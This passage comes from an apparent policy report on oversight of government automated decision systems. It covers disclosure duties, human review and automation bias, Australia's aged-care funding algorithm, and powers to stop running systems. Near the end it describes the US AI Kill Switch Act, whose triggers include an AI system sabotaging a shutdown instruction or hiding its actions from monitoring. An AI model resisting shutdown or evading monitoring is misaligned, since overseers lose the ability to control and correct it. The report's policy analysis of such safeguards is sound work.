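- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The body must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems, but the database entry includes only a summary. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot read, so a person refused asylum could not use the database to find out which system was involved.

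The act also has rules on telling people about high-risk systems, keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, as well as powers to stop a system. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Compliance therefore can't be measured yet. Until the duties apply, people challenging automated decisions have to rely mainly on other laws, such as the GDPR.

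### What the Australian review found

Australia's review concerned agencies' existing duty under the Freedom of Information Act to publish "operational information", which includes the rules and practices they use to make decisions affecting the public. An agency that fails to publish a rule must not apply it to the disadvantage of anyone who could lawfully have avoided that disadvantage by knowing the rule. OAIC regards the use of automation as operational information, although its guidelines did not include this at the time.

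The regulator identified 64 statutes that permit automated decisions and 23 agencies with authority under them. Jobberns and Guihot had found 35 such statutes. In a desktop review in October 2025, the regulator's staff checked whether a member of the public could find out through fairly simple searches that an agency automated its decisions. They read websites, AI transparency statements and publication plans, and searched for phrases such as "automated decision", but did not question the agencies.

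OAIC published the results in January 2026:

- 4 agencies disclosed that they used automation in decisions.
- 9 mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.
- 10 did not mention it.
- None had published a policy or guidelines on it.

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automation were the tax office, Services Australia, and the departments responsible for veterans and health. Each did something well. The veterans' department, for example, listed the services where it might use automation and the laws that allowed it. But none made clear how it used automation in practice.

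Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they automate decisions. The other 19 did not necessarily break the law, because an agency may have authority to automate without using it. OAIC searched the web for outside evidence, such as media reports, that these agencies automated decisions. It reports finding such evidence for two of them in the text, but lists three in its table of results. The disclosure rate is therefore 4 out of 6 or 7 if only agencies with some evidence of use count, and 4 out of 23 if all of them automate. The web search would miss any system that nobody had written about.

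An agency's statement about AI can leave out automation. One regulatory agency said online that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. OAIC then found that the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator need not be AI, but readers would not have learned about the calculator from it.

Many Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, University of Sydney researchers found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

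Another duty begins on 10 December 2026, according to OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). Any organisation covered by the Privacy Act must then state in its privacy policy whether it uses programs to make, or largely determine, decisions with serious effects on people. It must also list the kinds of decision and personal information involved, according to Mondaq. The duty will cover fixed-rule programs as well as AI. But a privacy policy describes an organisation's general practice, so a person who receives a refusal letter may still not know whether a program decided her case.

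### The case against disclosure

The most obvious danger of disclosure is gaming. If a fraud team publishes the exact amount that triggers a check, dishonest claimants can stay just below it. The risk indicators in Canada's questionnaire include the possibility of people exploiting a system.

The risk of helping cheats is a good reason to keep some detection thresholds secret, but not to hide the rules that determine what someone is owed. People are entitled to arrange their affairs around those rules, and Australia's ban on applying unpublished rules is based on the assumption that they will. Publishing Robodebt's averaging method would have given cheats little help, but it would have shown honest recipients why their debts were wrong. An agency can give a fraud threshold to an auditor while telling the public only that the system exists, what it is for and how often it makes mistakes.

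Security raises a similar problem, because technical details may help an attacker. The UK government is still studying how to balance openness against cyber threats, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Canada's 2023 text required departments to release custom source code that the government owned, but exempted code that processed highly classified data. Exemptions like this are easier to defend than leaving a whole system off the register, since naming a benefits calculator reveals little that an attacker could use.

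Agencies also object to the extra work. Australia's Department of Education, responding to draft changes to the publication guidelines, accepted that transparency matters but warned about the "additional administrative burden". The Attorney-General's Department pointed out that agencies already have several transparency duties that relate to automation. If an agency has to describe the same system in a privacy policy, an AI statement and a freedom of information plan, a single shared record would save work. The work also has to be weighed against the number of decisions a system makes. Canada's questionnaire has 106 questions, and the invented agency issues 2.4 million decisions a year.

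The objection that nobody reads these records is harder to answer, because most benefit claimants will never open a government register. But a register can still help them if a few specialists read it and follow up on what they find. Wirtschafter analysed the American inventories, and GAO found faults in them. In Australia, ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of agencies' AI statements so readers can see what has changed.

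Each entry in Canada's register lists a system's purpose, description and use, and whether the government or a vendor built it. Even a specialist could not tell from those details if 2 percent of the system's decisions were wrong. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) commits the government to adding information on quality checks, measures of success and bias. The government plans to publish a second version of the register by the end of 2026.

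## Can a human reviewer keep an automated system in check?

A published error rate can show that a system makes mistakes, but governments usually rely on human reviewers to correct individual decisions. An official looks at the system's result before it takes effect, or afterwards if the person affected complains, and can replace it. Reviewers catch some errors, particularly when they know facts the system lacks, but they miss many. Some agencies have also given the job to people with no power to change the result.

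### The case for a reviewer

A program can use only the facts it was designed to record. An official who talks to a claimant may learn why she missed a deadline, or notice that a figure in her file cannot be right. The official can also explain the decision to her and report a recurring fault.

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from Allegheny County's child welfare scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the system to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family to compare with the score.

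### What the GDPR and UK law require

Article 22 of the GDPR allows decisions based solely on automated processing only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

Human involvement before a decision can therefore take the case outside article 22, while involvement afterwards is a safeguard for someone who has already received an automated refusal. European data protection authorities have advised that token involvement is not enough to take a case outside the article, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

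The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of article 22. According to Leiu's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the general ban on solely automated decisions largely ended on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make such decisions on any of the usual legal grounds for processing data if it tells people about the automation, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many disability and care decisions depend on.

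These rules apply only if a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement". Leiu interprets this to mean that a person's intervention can actually change the outcome. The UK regulator earlier advised that the involvement should come after the automated result and relate to the actual outcome. A minister can use regulations to change what counts as meaningful, so the government can redefine a test that its own agencies have to meet.

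Neither law sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Do people catch the errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because a reviewer's presence makes a faulty system seem acceptable and shifts blame away from the agency and the vendor. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence to public review.

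Later experiments mostly support his doubts about reviewers, although they tested different things. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make simulated hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice that a system treats a whole group worse.

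Specialists can also miss individual errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. All of them could have checked the suggestion against the scan in front of them.

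Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. However, officials may be just as quick to accept advice from people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants in the third experiment did not, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made them more alert to discrimination. These results are encouraging about officials' attitudes to computers, but they do not show that officials catch mistakes.

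Even a fairly good reviewer may add little to an accurate system. Suppose officials at the invented benefits agency check all 200,000 monthly decisions, 4,000 of which are wrong. They correct half of the errors, but also wrongly change 1 percent of the 196,000 correct decisions:

- Errors corrected: 2,000
- New errors: 1,960
- Errors left: 4,000 − 2,000 + 1,960 = 3,960

The reviewers' checks have reduced the total by only 40. The result would be much better if reviewers concentrated on cases where they had information the system lacked.

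### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a large test of what happens when the person who knows the case cannot change the result. The tool determines how much government-funded home care an older person can receive. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers, using up to 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another rates how urgently the person needs help. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that the eight levels range from $10,731 to $78,106 a year. An error of one level can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year.

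The government collected data for the tool in a 2023 trial covering 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry then reviewed the data, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include part of their report. The consultants called it prudent to run this kind of system for a period without letting it directly affect funding. Their opinion took into account that a human might still make the final decision, and they did not examine whether the system was good enough to operate without one.

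The department's May 2025 guidance still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025). The department had reversed this by the time the tool became mandatory on 1 November. Its internal talking points stated that for ongoing home support the result "must be accepted by the assessor". Assessors could override it only to recommend certain short-term programs or residential care. An official would still formally issue the decision, but the aged-care rules did not allow that official to choose a different level.

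The department's reason was that people with similar needs should receive the same funding, wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. This is a serious argument, since assessors differ, and a generous one may use up money that someone else needs just as much. The department also said that the algorithm took account of complicating factors in a person's life. But an algorithm can be consistent and still give too little to everyone with the same unusual condition.

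Complaints soon followed. iTnews reported that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had deteriorated were given less support than before. In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The algorithm did rely on what assessors entered, but the department had forbidden them to correct the tool. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reported that the department still blamed assessors when results were wrong.

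Because assessors control the inputs but not the result, they also have a reason to enter whatever answers will produce the level they think is right. If some do, the department will have worse data for improving the algorithm and won't learn how often assessors disagreed with the result.

### What the reviews found

A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November, iTnews reported. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives a higher count of 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them, with these results among them:

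| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The department changed or set aside 59 percent of the 224 decisions that it either upheld or altered. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a good case, so this figure is not the tool's error rate. But a second look often changed the decision, and the assessor who had met the person could not provide one.

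The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026 and published its report on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

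The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often it made mistakes. The case against the tool so far is based on its legal design, the complaints about it and the lack of proper checks. The investigation also found that the department had not verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Letting assessors override the algorithm would help less if some of them were not qualified to do so.

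The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how it turned answers into results. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because the tool follows set rules and equations that its makers can read, but the aged-care rules left out the equations for complicating factors. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

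### Parliament's attempts to restore an override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. iTnews reported that it had passed the Senate but not the lower house.

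The government preferred narrower changes. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, whose rapid decline the tool had repeatedly failed to rate as urgent. It then let assessors refer complex cases to the department when the funding level did not seem to match the person's needs. The Ombudsman doubted that this was enough. A further review route, for exceptional circumstances, was due to open in January 2027. The government also promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

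Kate Chaney, an independent MP with her own bill on government automation, complained that the government's late fix covered only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care (speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*). That wording matters because in the hardest cases the evidence could support more than one level. An assessor may have good clinical reasons to choose level 5 over the tool's level 4, but still be unable to call level 4 clearly incorrect.

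In November 2026 a Senate committee recommended an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithm at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This would let the clinician who gathered the evidence correct a mistake before it affected anyone's care. A later review might take months, which is too long for a very ill person.

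The aged-care tool would probably fail the UK's test of meaningful human involvement if that test applied in Australia. The assessor's work comes before the automated result, and neither the assessor nor the official who issues the decision can choose a different funding level. The department can change the level on review, but only after the decision has been made. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that, unlike Robodebt, the tool involves a human interview, but that interview does not check what the algorithm does with the answers.

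### The asylum refusal that cited a missing document

Reviewers who have full authority can fail too. In July 2026 a judge of the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, considered the case of a woman who had fled forced child marriage and severe violence. The Home Office had refused her claim, citing a policy document about her country. According to epicenter.works, that document appears never to have existed.

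The role of AI is less certain. In the same account, the judge noted that the refusal letter had the hallmarks of AI-generated text and suggested that the reference was probably a hallucination, meaning that a language model had invented it, which would be an extremely serious failing if confirmed. The judge found that the refusal relied on a document nobody could locate, but only suspected that AI had produced the reference. The case does not establish that a computer decided the woman's claim or even drafted the letter.

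The Home Office sent a refusal without making sure that the document it cited existed, whether a person or a machine wrote the reference. If an official did use a language model, they would have had to look for the document as well as read the letter carefully, because an invented title can look just like a real one. Specialised legal AI systems give false or invented answers in roughly 17 to 33 percent of cases, according to figures cited by epicenter.works, so anyone who uses one to draft a refusal has to check every source.

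### What a working override needs

Reviewers need time to form their own view. If officials at the invented agency spent five minutes on each of its 200,000 monthly decisions, the agency would need about 16,700 hours of review a month, or some 110 full-time staff. At half an hour per decision, it would need more than 650 staff. An agency that automates to save staff will not pay for this, so it has to choose which cases get a proper review. Refusals, large debts and decisions that cut someone's support are obvious candidates, along with a random sample of the rest.

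The reviewer also needs the reasons for the system's result, which Dutch tax staff did not get with their risk scores, and information that the system did not use. It may help to have the reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the system's, so that the system's result cannot influence it. This takes longer, but it shows how often the two decisions differ.

Authority means that the reviewer can change the result immediately, for any lawful reason. If reviewers have to ask a manager, disagreeing with the system takes more work than agreeing, although Allegheny's staff sometimes did it anyway. The power also has to belong to someone who handles cases, not just to the head of the agency, as it does in Australia's disability insurance scheme.

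Officials must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalised. Australia's health department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach", but a company that depends on the department for work may still discourage its staff from overriding the system. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that some assessors quit rather than approve decisions they thought harmful.

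An agency still has to monitor overrides, since reviewers can be careless or biased. It can do this fairly by having a second official judge a sample of cases without knowing who or what made the original decision. It can also slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch. Without such a test, a low override rate could mean either that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking.

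### AI systems that audit decisions

Another AI system might be able to check every automated decision if people cannot. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could let courts, legislatures and the public examine government decisions at far lower cost. He says overseers have long had to settle for checking procedure because they could not master the technical substance. An AI system could go through a large record for them and pick out the assumptions a decision depends on.

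Caputo would change American administrative law in three ways:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, documenting its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect amended the rule a system applied would need a new legal process.
- Courts would stop deferring to an agency's expertise and instead check that it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He calls this "deference to audit".

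One evaluation of a system can cover many decisions, so oversight costs would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic version with existing technology, though they would have to test it in each field.

Suppose the invented agency uses an AI auditor to check all 200,000 decisions. The auditor flags 90 percent of the 4,000 errors and, by mistake, 1 percent of the correct decisions. Officials would have 5,560 flagged cases to read, and nearly two-thirds of them would contain a real error. That is a much better use of their time than reading files without the auditor, when only one in 50 would contain an error.

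The calculation assumes that the auditor's mistakes are independent of the system's. Language models often learn from similar data and tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the auditor from another supplier may not solve the problem.

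Suppose 3,000 of the agency's 4,000 errors come from one misreading of the statute, and the auditor applies the same misreading. It would approve all 3,000 and flag only 900 of the other 1,000 errors. The agency would then have 3,100 wrong decisions that appeared to have passed an independent audit. The auditor would also miss errors if it checked decisions against the agency's own rules rather than the law. If it had used Robodebt's averaging method as its standard, for example, it would have confirmed many false debts.

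Human reviewers can look for these shared errors by taking a random sample of the decisions the auditor approved and deciding each case again from the statute and the original evidence. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 16 wrong decisions, 15 of them from the same misreading.

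## Who can stop a system that is already running?

The invented benefits agency makes 4,000 wrong decisions a month. If six months pass between a clear warning and the system being switched off, it will make 24,000 in that time. If 5 percent of the people affected appeal and win, their appeals correct 1,200 of those decisions and the other 22,800 stand.

Switching the system off also harms people. The system handles 200,000 cases a month, but the agency's staff can handle only 50,000, so the backlog would grow by 150,000 a month. The system would have decided 147,000 of each month's 150,000 correctly. After six months, 900,000 people would be waiting, some of them with no other income.

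In the first month, the stop spares at most 4,000 people a wrong decision and makes 150,000 wait. To do more good than harm, it has to prevent errors at least 37.5 times as bad as the delay. A false debt that ends in bankruptcy might be that much worse than a late payment, but an underpayment of $10 is not. The stop becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, because the queue keeps growing.

The fallback that a shutdown power needs does not have to match the normal service. The agency could keep paying existing recipients the amount it last confirmed, make provisional payments to new claimants, and have its staff concentrate on refusals. Debts can wait, so a system that only raises debts, as Robodebt did, is much easier to stop than one that pays benefits. Stopping it means the state gets its money later, but the delay does not leave anyone hungry.

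### What a power to stop has to settle

The law professor Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a machine depends on law and organisation as much as on a button. He asks four questions about any stop:

- What can someone interrupt?
- Who may do it?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts?

Anyone may press the red button on an escalator to stop the whole machine, and anyone can see when a rider's clothing has caught. At an oil refinery, an abrupt stop can itself cause an explosion, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. A benefits system poses a different difficulty because nobody nearby can see the danger.

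The way an agency builds a system determines which parts it can stop. Suppose again that 3,000 of the invented agency's 4,000 monthly errors come from one misreading of the statute, and that the misread provision applies to 20,000 cases a month. If the agency can take those cases out of the system, its staff have time to decide them all. This would prevent up to 3,000 errors a month without creating a backlog, provided that staff read the statute correctly. If the agency can only switch off the whole system, it has to either accept the errors or let a backlog build up.

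Stopping new decisions leaves the old ones in force. Perez makes this point about AI agents, whose messages and payments remain after someone halts the agent, but it applies equally to a simple program. MiDAS, for example, arranged to intercept people's tax refunds. Turning off its fraud findings would not by itself have cancelled an interception it had already requested, so a complete stop would also have to freeze collection.

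The person who notices a fault is often not allowed to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A benefits agency could similarly let any caseworker recommend suspending an automated system and require a named official to respond.

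Stopping a system does not require complete evidence. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. Waiting for proof would have put more passengers at risk. Waiting is less dangerous in most benefits cases, but errors accumulate, and no single one may look serious enough to justify stopping the system. An agency could set a threshold for stopping in advance, such as 20 tribunal decisions that reject the same rule.

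Perez's question about whose knowledge counts concerns people outside the organisation running the system. When a train passenger pulls an alarm, the railway treats it as valid information for the driver. By contrast, most AI laws rely on what the regulated company knows. Under the EU AI Act, people can complain to a regulator, but the regulator only has to take the complaint into account. Yet a claimant with payslips may know something about a false debt that the agency does not.

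### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez tried to measure this using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused. He had two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classify 1,400 incidents independently. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of those incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, someone had the means to stop it but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either legal authority or technology was missing. Perez found that authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. He defines legal authority broadly enough to include the institutions needed to use it.

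| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

A wrong benefit decision is mainly an economic harm, and authority was missing in 92 percent of the cases of economic harm. This fits what is known about government systems, since a program that sends debt notices is technically easy to switch off.

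Automatic cut-offs stopped only 32 of the 241 systems that were halted. Companies and other private organisations stopped 76, government agencies 58 and courts 41, while platforms or infrastructure providers cut off the other 34.

These figures have serious limits. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so systems stopped before they did much damage are less likely to appear in it. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. Perez settled disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and reclassified five.

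The finding about legal authority depends heavily on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes. He counted them as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty to deal with them. Someone who thinks the main problem is a lack of reliable screening technology would classify many of these cases as technical gaps instead. The database also consists mostly of deepfakes, defamation, misinformation and similar harms, and Perez reports no separate rate for government systems, so his results are weak evidence of how often states stop their own systems.

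The classification also shows little about how long a system ran before it was stopped. Perez counts Robodebt as a court-ordered stop because of *Amato*, but by then the scheme had run for more than four years and the government had already stopped relying on averages alone.

Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. American courts have used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

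That year, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep considering the scores, subject to warnings about their limits. Perez says COMPAS stayed in use because neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. But this looks more like an unused power than a missing one, because the Wisconsin court could have barred the scores from sentencing in its state and chose not to. Perez accepts that the two can be hard to tell apart.

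### Few AI laws contain a power to stop

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping: the EU AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law.

Most of these laws would do little for someone with a false debt. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the system's labelling. The Chinese rules mainly concern illegal content and security threats. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam goes furthest, because its authorities can require a developer or supplier to suspend or recall a system after a serious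 incident.

However, the survey understates what can be done about government systems because it covers only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. It leaves out data protection law, the ordinary powers of courts, and rules governments have written for their own agencies.

### The agency that runs the system

The agency running a system can usually stop it fastest, since it controls the software and needs nobody else's permission. Michigan's unemployment agency turned off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings before the federal settlement required it to. But the agency also has the most to lose from admitting a mistake, and it may depend on the savings the system produces.

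Two rules are meant to turn the agency's freedom to stop a system into a duty. One is article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the act does not define. For a benefits system, a sensible reading would be that existing payments continue.

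Under article 26, a deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used according to the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. A deployer can be a public authority, although Perez describes these stops as controlled by private actors. When a benefits agency uses a high-risk system, for example, article 26 places these duties on the state itself.

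The duty's weakness is that the agency decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk. The agency also relies on instructions written by the provider and may lack the information to judge them. Neither article will apply to benefits systems until December 2027. The act also generally does not count a program as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

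US federal agencies must discontinue any high-impact use of AI that does not meet minimum standards set by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The standards include testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, and a memo of April 2025 gave agencies a year to meet them. According to *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025), an earlier memo, from 2024, already called for clear authority inside each agency to pause or restrict AI.

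OMB's rule is valuable because it requires an agency by default to stop using a system that does not meet the standards, even if nobody has proved that the system harmed anyone. But the agency assesses its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive a standard if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. An agency with 200,000 cases a month and too few staff could readily make the second argument. Without a fallback, the agency may therefore use the duty to discontinue a system as a reason for a waiver.

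### Regulators

A regulator has less reason to protect the system but needs legal grounds to stop it. In the EU, article 58 of the GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. This power applies to any kind of software, so authorities can use it against a fixed-rule program that the AI Act does not cover. They could also temporarily limit one use of the data and leave the rest of the system running.

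The Austrian ban on the AMS jobseeker system relied on this power. The case also shows the harm a mistaken stop can do, since a court cleared the system only after the project had ended.

Data protection law also covers only some of the ways a system can fail. A program may have a lawful basis for using every item of data and still misapply the benefits statute. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which may let a data protection authority intervene over a false debt, but the authority does not specialize in social security law.

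Article 79 of the AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the act, another power over running systems. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system. This power is separate from the stop button required by article 14, which Perez correctly says no public authority can invoke.

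The act defines a recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. Perez acknowledges in his notes that this definition extends the regulator's powers to systems in operation. A regulator can therefore have a running system stopped under article 79, although it cannot shut the system down itself.

The power is still slow. The regulator has to evaluate the system first, and in 15 working days, or three weeks, the invented agency would make almost 2,800 more wrong decisions. If the system presents a risk but complies with the act, the regulator has to rely on article 82, which lets it require the operator to take appropriate measures to remove the risk. There is also some doubt about whether systems that an agency builds for itself can be recalled, because the definition of a recall refers to a system "made available to deployers".

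### Courts

A court can stop a system by removing its legal basis. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague removed the legal basis for SyRI after civil rights organisations challenged the legislation behind it. SyRI combined personal data from different Dutch authorities to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life under article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so people could not check how the system had assessed them. The court concluded that the legislation was not transparent enough and had too few safeguards, and declared it to have no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

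The organisations did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. The secrecy around SyRI would have made that very hard to prove, but it helped them win their challenge to the legislation. In *Amato*, by contrast, one recipient challenged her own debt. A challenge to the legislation can stop a whole system, but it requires a claimant with the money and expertise to bring it and a court with the power to strike down or disregard the law.

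Public law was also the basis for 28 of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's study. In one, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Perez concludes that courts deal better with large, systemic harms than with small ones spread across many people, who may each have too little at stake to sue. Courts also mostly act after the damage has begun. A court can make a temporary order while it considers a case, but American federal courts do so only if irreparable harm is likely. A family about to lose its home could probably show this, but someone facing a $300 debt might struggle to.

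Courts can also overturn an order to stop a system. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government replaced the order with another to the same effect, and an appeals court later held that this was not contempt of court. Perez cites research estimating that the suspension led to the loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. A regulator that shut down a whole benefits system over one faulty rule could likewise be challenged for assuming that the rest of the system was just as faulty.

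### Legislatures

A legislature can end a system by repealing the law that permits it, or give someone else the power to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026 by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, takes the second approach. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the Secretary's power as one for certain emergencies.

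Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the bill would cover systems that were developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power and bring the company at least $500 million in annual revenue. Possible triggers include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. AI agents may resist interruption in such ways, although Perez found only two examples among his 1,213 incidents.

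Under the bill, the government would order the company to act rather than shut the system down itself. The order would be proportionate to the danger and might begin with restricting access or disabling one capability. The company would have to carry it out, preserve its records and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but Perez notes that this would not suspend the order. Congress had not passed the bill by early October 2026.

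Even if the bill passes, it will do little for people harmed by systems like Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt. Both were ordinary programs that cost far less to develop than the bill's threshold. Robodebt unlawfully claimed well over $100 million, but its software worked as its designers intended, and the bill mainly addresses systems that escape their developers' control.

An order under the act could still affect public services, because if Homeland Security shut down a widely used language model, every agency that relied on it would suddenly need a fallback. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The bill does let the government require companies to prepare to move dependent services to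 a backup system or an earlier version.

### Pausing a city's automated systems

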